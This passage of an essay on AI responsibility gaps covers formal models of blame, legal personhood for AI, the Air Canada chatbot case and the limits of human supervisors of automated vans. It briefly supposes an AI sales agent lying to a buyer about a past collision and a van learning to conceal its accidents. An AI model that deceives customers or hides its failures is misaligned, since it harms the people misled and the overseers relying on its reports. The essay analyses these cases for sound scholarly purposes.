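Logicians have defined responsibility gaps precisely enough to calculate where they occur. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider a fixed number of agents who act one after another, once each, with each knowing what the earlier ones did. A formula γ specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. An agent *i* is responsible for a failure if γ is violated and *i* had some action that would have guaranteed γ, given the earlier actions and whatever the later agents did. Writing vᵢ for the action of agent *i*, this becomes:

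Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for a failure, and a responsibility gap occurs when no agent is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the same definition and treats the gap as the set of all combinations of actions that end in a failure for which no agent is responsible.

Suppose the van stops at the skip and its software proposes to pull out. The proposal is sound if the lane is clear and unsound if a cyclist is in it. The van goes unless the supervisor vetoes the proposal. Let u mean that the proposal is unsound and a that the supervisor allows it. If the only failure is a collision, then γ = ¬(u ∧ a). After a collision, the software counts as responsible because a sound proposal would have guaranteed safety whatever the supervisor did. The supervisor is responsible too, because he could see the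 cyclist and could have vetoed the proposal. Adding a supervisor with a good view has therefore produced diffusion, and blame can now be shifted between him and the software.

Now suppose his screen has frozen, so that sound and unsound proposals look the same to him. For such cases, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) adds that an agent is responsible only if he also knew which action would have prevented the failure. In the paper's example, Bob draws the shorter of two straws. He could have avoided it by picking the other one, but he couldn't tell them apart, so he is not responsible for picking it.

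The frozen screen seems to excuse the supervisor in the same way, but it does not yet do so. If collisions are the only failure, he knows an action that always prevents them, which is to veto everything. He is excused only if a needless veto also counts as a failure, so that no single action is right in both situations. The four combinations come out as follows:

| What counts as a failure | The supervisor can tell sound proposals from unsound ones | The supervisor cannot tell |
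|---|---|---|
| A collision only | Software and supervisor are both responsible | Both are still responsible, since he could have vetoed everything |
| A collision or a needless veto | The supervisor alone is responsible | Nobody is responsible |

When a needless veto counts as a failure, the software no longer counts as responsible, because even a sound proposal can't guarantee success if the supervisor may wrongly block it. If the screen works, success depends on the supervisor alone. If the screen is frozen, neither the software nor the supervisor had an action that they knew would succeed, so there is a responsibility gap. Replacing the software with the developer changes little, since the developer could also have prevented every collision by making the van wait for ever. The gap arises in this example only because people want the van to be useful as well as safe, and nobody has the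 information to guarantee both.

The model has only two outcomes, success and failure, so it rates a late delivery as badly as a broken leg. A supervisor whose screen has frozen should stop the van and let the groceries arrive late. He would have a better excuse for not intervening if he were overseeing a system that shoots down incoming rockets, where a needless veto could also kill people.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) show that when two agents act in turn and know each other's moves, the only way to avoid diffusion of responsibility is to make one of them a dictator. A dictator can bring about either decision whatever the other agent does. The chain could let the supervisor order or stop the manoeuvre regardless of the software, or it could remove his veto so that the software decides. If each side can only block the manoeuvre, both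 are responsible whenever it goes ahead.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers another way to deal with a gap, which is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. If a conference paper goes unreviewed because nobody was assigned to review it, no reviewer is responsible, but the committee chair, who could have assigned one, is responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that with *n* agents acting in turn, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*, provided that success was possible. The proof assumes that later agents know what earlier ones did, so it does not cover the frozen screen. But the idea still applies to the chain, because the chain could have supplied reliable screens, and the supervisor would then have been responsible for any failure.

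These definitions have some odd consequences because they require a guarantee. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot prevent the execution and so is not responsible for it. Under these definitions the board is not responsible either, because the governor might have refused even if the board had agreed. Jiang and Naumov present this as a gap that remains even when decisions are made in sequence, though they acknowledge another sense in which the board did bring about the death. A stop button that worked only if two supervisors pressed it would create the same kind of gap, yet few people would excuse a supervisor who saw the cyclist and refused to press it.

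The definitions rest on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Jiang and Naumov cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for it, but Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to argue against it. A supervisor who sees the cyclist and decides to let the van hit her seems blameworthy even if, unknown to him, his button is disconnected. So a gap in the formal sense is a reason to look more closely at an arrangement, but it does not prove that nobody deserves blame.

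### Answering for the risk

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that a system either can bear responsibility or cannot, and that current AI systems cannot, so responsibility is concentrated on designers, deployers and operators. Matthias also holds that the machine bears no responsibility, but he asked whether these people meet the conditions for it. The machine's failure to meet those conditions does not show that the people meet them, so it is possible that no one is responsible.

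A better reply is that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, 2017) argues that everyday ideas about responsibility can cover autonomous machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (Peter Königs, 2022) challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they matter. We already blame people who take unreasonable risks with things they can't control, such as dangerous animals, and it is not clear why machines should be different.

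*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* develops the reply with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew that he might have a seizure, weighed the risk and drove anyway, so he is responsible. Someone who buys a self-driving car likewise knows that such cars sometimes hit cyclists, even though nobody can say when or where. On this reply, premise 1 is false if "enough control" means control over the machine at the time of the harm, because control over the decision to use it is enough.

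The chapter concedes that this reply is limited, because a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. It was easy to foresee that the van might hit a cyclist, but not that it would merge a bicycle into the outline of a skip. Foreseeing the harm in general terms should usually be enough for responsibility. A driver with epilepsy, for example, can be responsible for hitting a cyclist without knowing in advance which one he will hit.

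The other limit is more serious. The driver seems blameworthy because he took an unreasonable risk. But if the chain's vans are safer than human drivers, and it tested and staffed them properly, its risk was reasonable and may even have been the right one to take. The chapter can still call the chain responsible, because it uses the word to mean a candidate for punishment, who might not deserve any. Calling the chain responsible in that sense does not identify anyone to blame. Königs, Köhler and colleagues could answer that no blameworthy person is missing, because there is no blame to assign when no one took an unreasonable risk.

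### Control by delegation

Other critics accept that responsibility requires control and reject premise 2. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even though the weapon selects the targets. Superiors can be responsible because they are in command, even if they don't make every decision. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, similarly describes an automated car as a junior partner in a collaboration with people, who give it its goals, supervise it and can update it or take it off the road. He assigns responsibility to the people in this managing role.

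This fits the supermarket chain well, since its decisions about routes and staffing could have prevented the collision. A defender of the responsibility gap can't just reply that the chain had no control over the van when the cyclist appeared, because a general has much the same lack of control when a soldier fires.

However, a general commands soldiers who understand orders and can answer for disobeying them. If a soldier commits a crime that the general did everything reasonable to prevent, the soldier is responsible, but nobody fills that role when the van does something that the chain did everything reasonable to prevent. Delegation therefore explains why managers are often responsible, but does not resolve Oimann's hard cases. In a 2020 reply to Nyholm, Roos de Jong objected that even after identifying all the people who manage a machine, we may not know how to divide responsibility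 among them, particularly if they never worked together. The van's developer and its supervisor have probably never spoken. This is the problem of many hands again, and it is a reason to divide people's duties more clearly, but it does not show that nobody is responsible.

### Responsibility without blame

Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disputes the step from the premises to the conclusion. Responsibility takes several forms, and a person can be answerable for a harm without being blameworthy. If the control and knowledge conditions apply only to blame, the argument shows at most that nobody is to blame, and it is misleading to say that nobody is responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places Tigard among those who seek a constructive way forward, along with Goetze, who argues that people can take on vicarious responsibility for a system because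 they are morally entangled with it. Parents may similarly apologise and pay for a window that their small child has broken.

Defenders of the gap can answer that they were talking about blame all along. A thorough accident report from the developer does not close Danaher's retribution gap. The other forms of responsibility can also fail, as when the doctor can't explain her diagnosis. Still, Tigard's reply makes the gap much less alarming. If those in the chain explain the collision, pay the cyclist's costs and change their staffing, they have done most of what she could reasonably ask, even if none of them deserves to suffer.

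Oimann and Tollon think that much of this dispute comes from an older disagreement about responsibility itself. On one view, whether a person is responsible depends on facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew, and our reactions merely track those facts. On the other view, which descends from the philosopher Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), people are responsible because our practices include responding to them with attitudes such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found no writer who holds the second view and also believes in a responsibility gap. This is unsurprising, because people can change a practice to include new cases, but doing so can't give the supervisor knowledge he didn't have.

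The second view makes evidence about ordinary attitudes relevant. *The Accountability Horizon* cites a study by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across networks of people and AI systems. But attitudes alone can't settle who is responsible, because small children would then become responsible as soon as most people started blaming them. Defenders of the view reply that an attitude must also be fitting. That seems right, but to explain why blame does not fit the supervisor with the frozen screen, they will probably mention what he could see and do. Control and knowledge would then still matter, but as part of what makes blame fitting.

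### Harms with no culprit

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that autonomous machines leave no gap in blame. Either the harm was blameless, or somebody is indirectly to blame, such as a designer or regulator who let an unsafe machine onto the road. They accept much of what Matthias says about individual harms but reject the further claim that someone ought to be to blame. They worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour less well than it should and so poses an unacceptable risk. On this account, the important question about the van is whether software that can confuse a bicycle with a skip was good enough to drive in a town.

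Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reached a related conclusion about weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build to a tolerance, a level of risk that society accepts because removing it would cost too much. If a bridge collapses in a storm far worse than its builders had a duty to plan for, people may die without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller argue that the same can be true of an autonomous weapon. They therefore reject Sparrow's demand that someone answer for every death, and ask instead whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians. They hold that governments have a duty to regulate the weapon's design to make that distribution fair.

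Santoni de Sio and Mecacci class Simpson and Müller as "deflationists", who neglect the other kinds of responsibility gap and underestimate how much AI disrupts our practices of blame. The criticism has some force, because bridge engineers have long experience of storms, whereas a developer may not know how often its software will misidentify objects in a town where it has never driven. Without a reliable estimate of the risk, nobody can tell whether a particular death fell within the tolerance or showed that the machine was unsafe, so a company could describe every accident as bad luck within an accepted level of risk. This is a reason for better testing and independent checks of the figures, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for a harm within a properly measured tolerance.

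The two replies also change who is responsible, and for what. A regulator who sets the tolerance too high is responsible for that decision, even though she has no connection with any particular collision. Much of the responsibility that seems to be missing after an accident is ordinary responsibility for earlier decisions like this one.

### Gaps worth having

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) takes a more favourable view of responsibility gaps. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs or harms somebody and no balance between them is right. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. People may pretend the choice isn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and suffer afterwards. Danaher argues that handing some of these choices to a machine spares everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is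 responsible for the choice in the usual way. He therefore does not dispute Matthias's argument, but denies that its conclusion is always bad.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap would probably not be a disaster. One purpose of blame is to prevent repetition, and a programmer can sometimes achieve that by correcting the software, even if there is no one to punish. Another purpose is to affirm that the victim mattered, and a funeral can do this too.

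The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles, which Naumov and Tao analyse, lends some support to the idea that a responsibility gap can be worth accepting. After the president gives the order, two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If a president wrongly decides against a launch, nobody is responsible in the formal sense, because nobody could have guaranteed one. Most people would accept that gap to make a launch harder.

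But a responsibility gap may benefit some people and harm others. In Danaher's example, the doctor is relieved of guilt, while the patient who doesn't get the ventilator loses the person who could have explained why. Fixing software also costs money, and a company may decide not to spend it if nobody can be blamed for leaving the software as it is. Danaher's argument is most persuasive when any choice would have been tragic and the machine follows rules that people have openly debated. The van's collision was different because no one had to choose between the cyclist and anybody else.

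### When autonomy is only partial

Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine is autonomous from everybody in every respect, but hardly any machine is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his reasoning to AI agents and says that users, developers and deployers lack "complete control" over them, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. Both points are true, but they do not show that nobody is responsible. Several people may still be partly to blame. Premise 2 requires that nobody has *enough* control, and partial control may well be enough, as it can be with a dog or an employee.

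The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can in theory detect, track and fire at people automatically, but its manufacturer has said that every customer requires an operator to enter a password before it fires. Sparrow's argument does not apply to the turret when it is used this way, because somebody approves the shooting. The argument would apply more strongly if a customer dropped the password requirement, even though the turret's abilities would be the same.

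Partial autonomy can also reduce a person's responsibility without removing it. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a soldier orders a semi-automatic drone to fire at a man it has identified as a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has caused it to pick the wrong man. The soldier is responsible, but less so than if he had found the man himself and shot him with a pistol. The manufacturer may be responsible for the rest. If the error had come from software that its makers had tested carefully, the soldier would still be partly responsible, but part of the responsibility might belong to nobody.

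So the general argument fails for partly supervised machines, because somebody usually controls a limit, a deployment or a stop button. A narrower version holds for a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, when everyone took only reasonable risks and nobody able to intervene could tell that the machine was wrong. On the facts so far, the van's collision probably isn't such a case. Cyclists swerve round obstacles every day, and a chain that gives one man ten vans to watch should expect him to be watching a different van when one goes wrong.

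## Can the machine itself answer for what it does?

The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that the machine cannot be responsible. If that assumption is wrong, the van could answer for a collision that was nobody else's fault, and there would be no gap. Hardly anyone thinks today's machines can be responsible, but philosophers disagree about what the machines lack and whether it matters.

### What a moral agent needs

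A moral agent is a being that others can properly hold responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. On what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception, only adult, rational humans qualify, because only they can reason about morality. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, divides the requirement into three conditions: the knowledge condition, the control condition, and the ability to judge what is right or wrong and respond to those judgements.

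The van falls shortest on moral judgement. Its software can weigh lateness against the risk of a collision, but it can't consider whether lateness should count for so much, or change the weighting because a resident gives it a good reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes several arguments that computers lack something necessary for moral responsibility. Stahl says that computers don't understand the meaning of the information they process, so they can't reason morally. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a machine's capacities come from engineering and programming, which undermines the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but lack sentience, the capacity to feel.

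Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is hard to limit to machines, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. List points out that parents help make their children who they are, yet the children answer for what they do as adults. Since Stahl made his argument in 2006, chatbots have become able to discuss moral questions fluently and offer a justification for almost anything they have done. A fluent justification can have had no influence on the act, so this doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that showing a reliable connection between a system's stated reasons and its behavior is harder than showing that it can state reasons.

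The role of sentience is more disputed. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that only conscious beings can be accountable, because it is rational to praise or punish a being only if it can feel states such as pride and shame. List thinks that consciousness may be necessary for a being to matter morally in its own right, but not for it to be responsible. The answer probably depends on what responsibility is. An unfeeling machine might one day be responsible if the basic form of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself, as Gardner holds, but never if responsibility means deserving to suffer.

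### Accountable like a dog

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) try to avoid questions about minds. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system passes these tests depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A van with frozen software fails the third test for its engineers, who see that it follows fixed rules, but its rules may seem to change to a resident who watches it take different streets as the roadworks move.

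Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the features under consideration. If the threshold is that a vehicle must never pass within a metre of a cyclist, a van is good if it always keeps that distance and evil if it ever fails to. They argue that such an agent can be accountable without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they compare these agents to dogs, which can damage property or save a life. We correct a dog that behaves badly without thinking it morally responsible, and we can similarly modify or delete bad software. Floridi and Sanders think this approach would free people from having to find a human culprit no matter what.

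But the van's software doesn't mind being deleted the way a dog minds being scolded, and deleting it doesn't pay for the cyclist's treatment. "Accountable" here also means something weaker than "answerable", since neither a dog nor the van can explain itself. Somebody has to decide that the software is bad, correct it and bear the cost. Deborah Johnson objects that calling the software a moral agent draws attention away from these people and from those who built and deployed it. Floridi and Sanders offer a workable way to identify machines that need correcting, but a person still has to answer to the cyclist for her injuries.

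### The comparison with companies

List's case is stronger because it starts with organizations, which most legal systems already hold responsible for what they do. He defines an intentional agent as anything that can act on beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, or on something that plays those roles. Companies and states meet this definition, and so do some AI systems.

List uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster to show why holding only individuals responsible may not be enough. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but after long legal proceedings no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. Holding the company itself responsible would have made up the shortfall. A company can be held responsible because it can have procedures for judging its own conduct, such as ethics committees,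 and outsiders can challenge it with reasons.

List sees nothing in electronic hardware that would stop an AI system from meeting the same conditions, though he doesn't claim that any existing system meets them. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance might have to back up that responsibility.

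Sparrow's objection that nobody can punish a machine seems to apply here too. The natural reply is that a company can't suffer either, but it can own things, so a court can fine it or make it pay compensation, and the state can withdraw its permission to operate. A van's own insurance could likewise pay the cyclist's costs.

The reply works for compensation but is less convincing for deterrence. A fine changes how a company behaves largely because its shareholders and managers don't want to lose money. List acknowledges that groups are made up of people, whereas people merely design and operate AI systems. He also considers the objection that companies respond to reasons only because their members do, and replies that how an organisation does so doesn't matter. That may be right about reasons, but a van with a bank account has no members who would mind losing the money. Its developer could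 program it to protect its balance. Fines might then affect its driving, but it might also learn to conceal its accidents.

Legal personhood could also shield the people behind a machine from responsibility. A legal person is anything that can hold its own rights and duties under the law, such as a company. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant also warned in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017) that legal personhood could shield people in this way.

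List answers that a company's legal personhood doesn't absolve its directors and managers, and that people would likewise remain responsible for a machine to the extent that they had knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. This is a good answer about blame, but under company law shareholders normally lose no more than they put in, even if the company owes more. Suppose the supermarket chain registers each van as a legal person with £10,000 in its account, and the cyclist's injury costs her £50,000. If she can sue only the van, she is £40,000 short.

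List's demand for assets and insurance would solve this if regulators set the amount high enough. But the money would come from the chain, and a law could require the chain to insure its vans. The cyclist would then receive the same amount whether or not the van counted as a person.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if something else already justifies holding the group responsible.

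### Personhood in pieces

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons and can divide up as it likes. A society could, for example, make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI systems itself, don't ask whether a machine deserves to be a person.

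They have some historical support. *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personhood from Roman law to companies, trusts and environmental entities, and argues that it has served practical goals of governance without reflecting moral agency. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that caused harm and, if its owners don't appear to defend it, sell it to pay for that harm. The practice developed because owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies.

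Leibo and colleagues apply the example to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harms somebody years later, there may be no owner to sue. Under their proposal, a court could seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, perhaps an entry in a register or a cryptographic address, so that people would know which system they were dealing with.

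On this view, whether the agent can pay matters much more than whether it can suffer. A ship is valuable and has to dock somewhere, but an agent may have spent its money on servers, and a copy of its software may be running in another country. Arresting a ship also pressures its owner to come to court to get it back, whereas an ownerless agent has nobody who would come.

Here too, developers could use the agent as a shield against liability. If victims could sue only the agent, a developer would have a reason to release agents and give up ownership of them. The proposal is therefore most useful as a last resort, in addition to any claim against the people who released the agent. It has little to offer in the van's case, where the owner is a supermarket chain and easy to find.

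Some legislatures have already rejected personhood for AI. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an Idaho law of 2022 and a Utah law of 2024 that forbid it.

### Attribution without personhood

Even if the law does not treat an AI system as a person, it still has to settle how to treat what the system does. Suppose the chain uses an AI agent to sell its old vans, and the agent tells a buyer that a van has never been in a collision, although the agent's records describe the van's collision with the cyclist. Nobody at the chain told the agent to lie or knew that it had. If the buyer's claim requires an intention to deceive, it seems that no person had one.

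In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a way to deal with such cases. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from behaviour, impute it from one party to another, and sometimes adopt it as a fiction because the law needs it to allocate blame and manage risk. A court could therefore treat the agent's statement as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule and attribute it to the chain. The law firm Jones Walker quotes the main idea in its summary of the paper: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Gervais and Nay propose five factors to help courts decide when conduct counts as intentional.

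This avoids both objections to personhood, because the chain can pay and cannot use a separate legal person to escape responsibility. The result would resemble an employer's vicarious liability.

Mukherjee and Chang discuss an older precedent from Roman law. Slaves were not legal persons, but they could do business with a fund called the *peculium*. If a master had ordered a transaction, he was fully liable for it. Otherwise, his liability for transactions related to the fund was limited to the fund's value. The example supports attributing an agent's acts to the person behind it without making the agent a legal person. But it also shows that attribution alone does not stop the agent from shielding that person, since the law can still cap what the person owes.

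Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, what it predicts as a proxy for foresight, and what safeguards it has as a proxy for care. This evidence would help courts trace fault back to developers, deployers and users.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) proposes a simpler approach, which treats AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and holds the people and organisations that use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A court would then ask whether the chain had taken enough care over what its agent told buyers. The court would not have to decide whether software can intend anything, but the buyer might have a weaker claim than fraud.

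Gervais and Nay's approach is most convincing as a way to make firms pay. It would be unfair to punish an employee for fraud because of an intention attributed to software that he neither controlled nor had reason to distrust. Nay also has a commercial interest in the question because he runs Norm Ai, which is building legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents (Nay, 2026, *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents*). That interest is a reason to look for support in actual decisions, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

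### The airline's chatbot

One such decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia. On the day in November 2022 when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and didn't get the refund, although an airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

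Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

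Rivers ruled against the airline because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

Rivers did not have to ask whether the chatbot intended anything, so the decision is closer to the objective standards in the Oxford Law Blogs post than to Gervais and Nay's theory. The case was also easy because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and misstating a refund policy takes very little technical autonomy. If an AI agent had negotiated a special fare that appeared nowhere in the airline's policies, the comparison with a static page would have fit less well. The tribunal would have had to decide whether the airline had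 given the agent authority to make the offer, but could have done so without treating the agent as a person.

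## Does a human supervisor actually control the system?

No machine in use today can answer for its own mistakes, so a company that runs one may point to the person who watches it. The supermarket chain can truthfully say that a supervisor with a stop button was on duty when its van hit the cyclist, but he needed more than a stop button to control the van.

To stop an autonomous delivery van from hitting a cyclist, a remote supervisor needs the authority to intervene, which he may lack in practice if his employer disciplines him for late deliveries. He also needs enough time to act and information about the street that doesn't come only from the software he is supervising. He must have the skill to recognise and correct a bad manoeuvre, and he must be paying attention when it begins. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. For example, a skilled driver with a clear view of the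 road on one screen can't help the cyclist while he is looking at another.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Automation can deprive a supervisor of skill, information and attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about operators in process industries, such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but they are badly prepared for both because they no longer run the plant by hand.

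Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. He may also have trouble diagnosing the fault, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned running it manually, but their successors will never have had that practice.

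A person also needs time to work out what is going on. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Since a takeover usually means something has gone wrong, the supervisor needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual at that moment.

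The same reasoning applies to the driver of a car at SAE level 3, who may be reading a newspaper when the car signals him to take over. He has to look up, find the other cars, judge their speeds and work out what his own car couldn't handle. He has one advantage over Bainbridge's operators, since he probably still drives by hand on other days. But he may have only seconds, whereas some plants can run for several minutes while the operator thinks. Bainbridge concludes that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. Feng and colleagues also list smooth handovers between software agents and users among the open questions for designers.

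People are bad at monitoring, even though it looks easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, going back to Mackworth's work in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

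Even an alert supervisor may not be able to recognise a mistake. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her point applies more to a clerk who has to check a credit score that software has calculated from hundreds of variables than to the van, where any driver can tell a bicycle from a skip.

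Bainbridge suggests some remedies. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Otherwise, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulator training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. These remedies cost money, and operators of the best automated systems may need the most training because they rarely intervene.

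### Ten vans and one supervisor

Whether a supervisor has enough time depends partly on how many requests for help come in and how long each one takes. If each of the chain's ten vans needs two minutes of help every twenty minutes, perhaps to get past a blocked road, the supervisor has twenty minutes of work in every twenty minutes. He could just keep up if the requests came exactly two minutes apart, but sometimes several will arrive at once and sometimes none will. He can't use a quiet minute to get ahead on later requests, so he never makes up the lost time and requests pile up.

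Having fewer vans helps more than one might expect. Assume that requests arrive at random and that each takes exactly two minutes. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ of his time, a standard result in queueing theory gives an average wait of ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes before he starts to help:

| Vans per supervisor | Share of his time spent helping | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 26 seconds |
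| 5 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

A real queue of vans can't grow forever, because a waiting van makes no new requests. But the queue stays short only because vans are standing still instead of delivering groceries.

Vans that need help but don't request it are a worse problem than delays. A supervisor with ten vans has no time to check any that haven't sent a request, and even a supervisor with five is occupied half the time. The van that hit the cyclist never sent a request, because its software didn't detect a problem. A supervisor could answer every request promptly and correctly and still miss a van that was about to injure somebody.

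### Accepting the machine's answer

When people do have time to check a machine, they often don't check it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. The van's supervisor may overlook a problem if he assumes that a van that hasn't asked for help doesn't need any. A doctor acts on incorrect advice if she changes a correct diagnosis because software disagrees.

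Researchers have to separate automation bias from ordinary error, since a doctor who agrees with a machine's wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes one method of counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This method misses problems that neither the machine nor the person detected.

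*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience made the fall smaller but did not prevent it. The review also reports a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Improving a system can therefore make people supervise it less carefully, as Bainbridge would have expected.

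Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public at identifying objects with AI advice. It found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, counting only cases where people abandoned their own answer for wrong advice. The radiologists' figures measure something different, which may partly explain the gap. But the effect seems to depend heavily on the task and on who is doing it.

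In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Evidence on whether time pressure has a similar effect is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

The European Union's AI Act responds to automation bias by requiring supervisors of high-risk systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Awareness is useful, but it doesn't give supervisors the other things they need, such as a manageable number of screens to watch.

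### When a reviewer makes things worse

People can also trust a machine too little. Suppose the supermarket chain uses software to decide refund claims, and 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000. She corrects 6 of the 20 wrong decisions but also overturns 49 of the 980 right ones. That leaves 14 of the original errors and adds 49 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to 63.

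She overturns only 5% of the right decisions, which doesn't sound like much. The trouble is that there are 49 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

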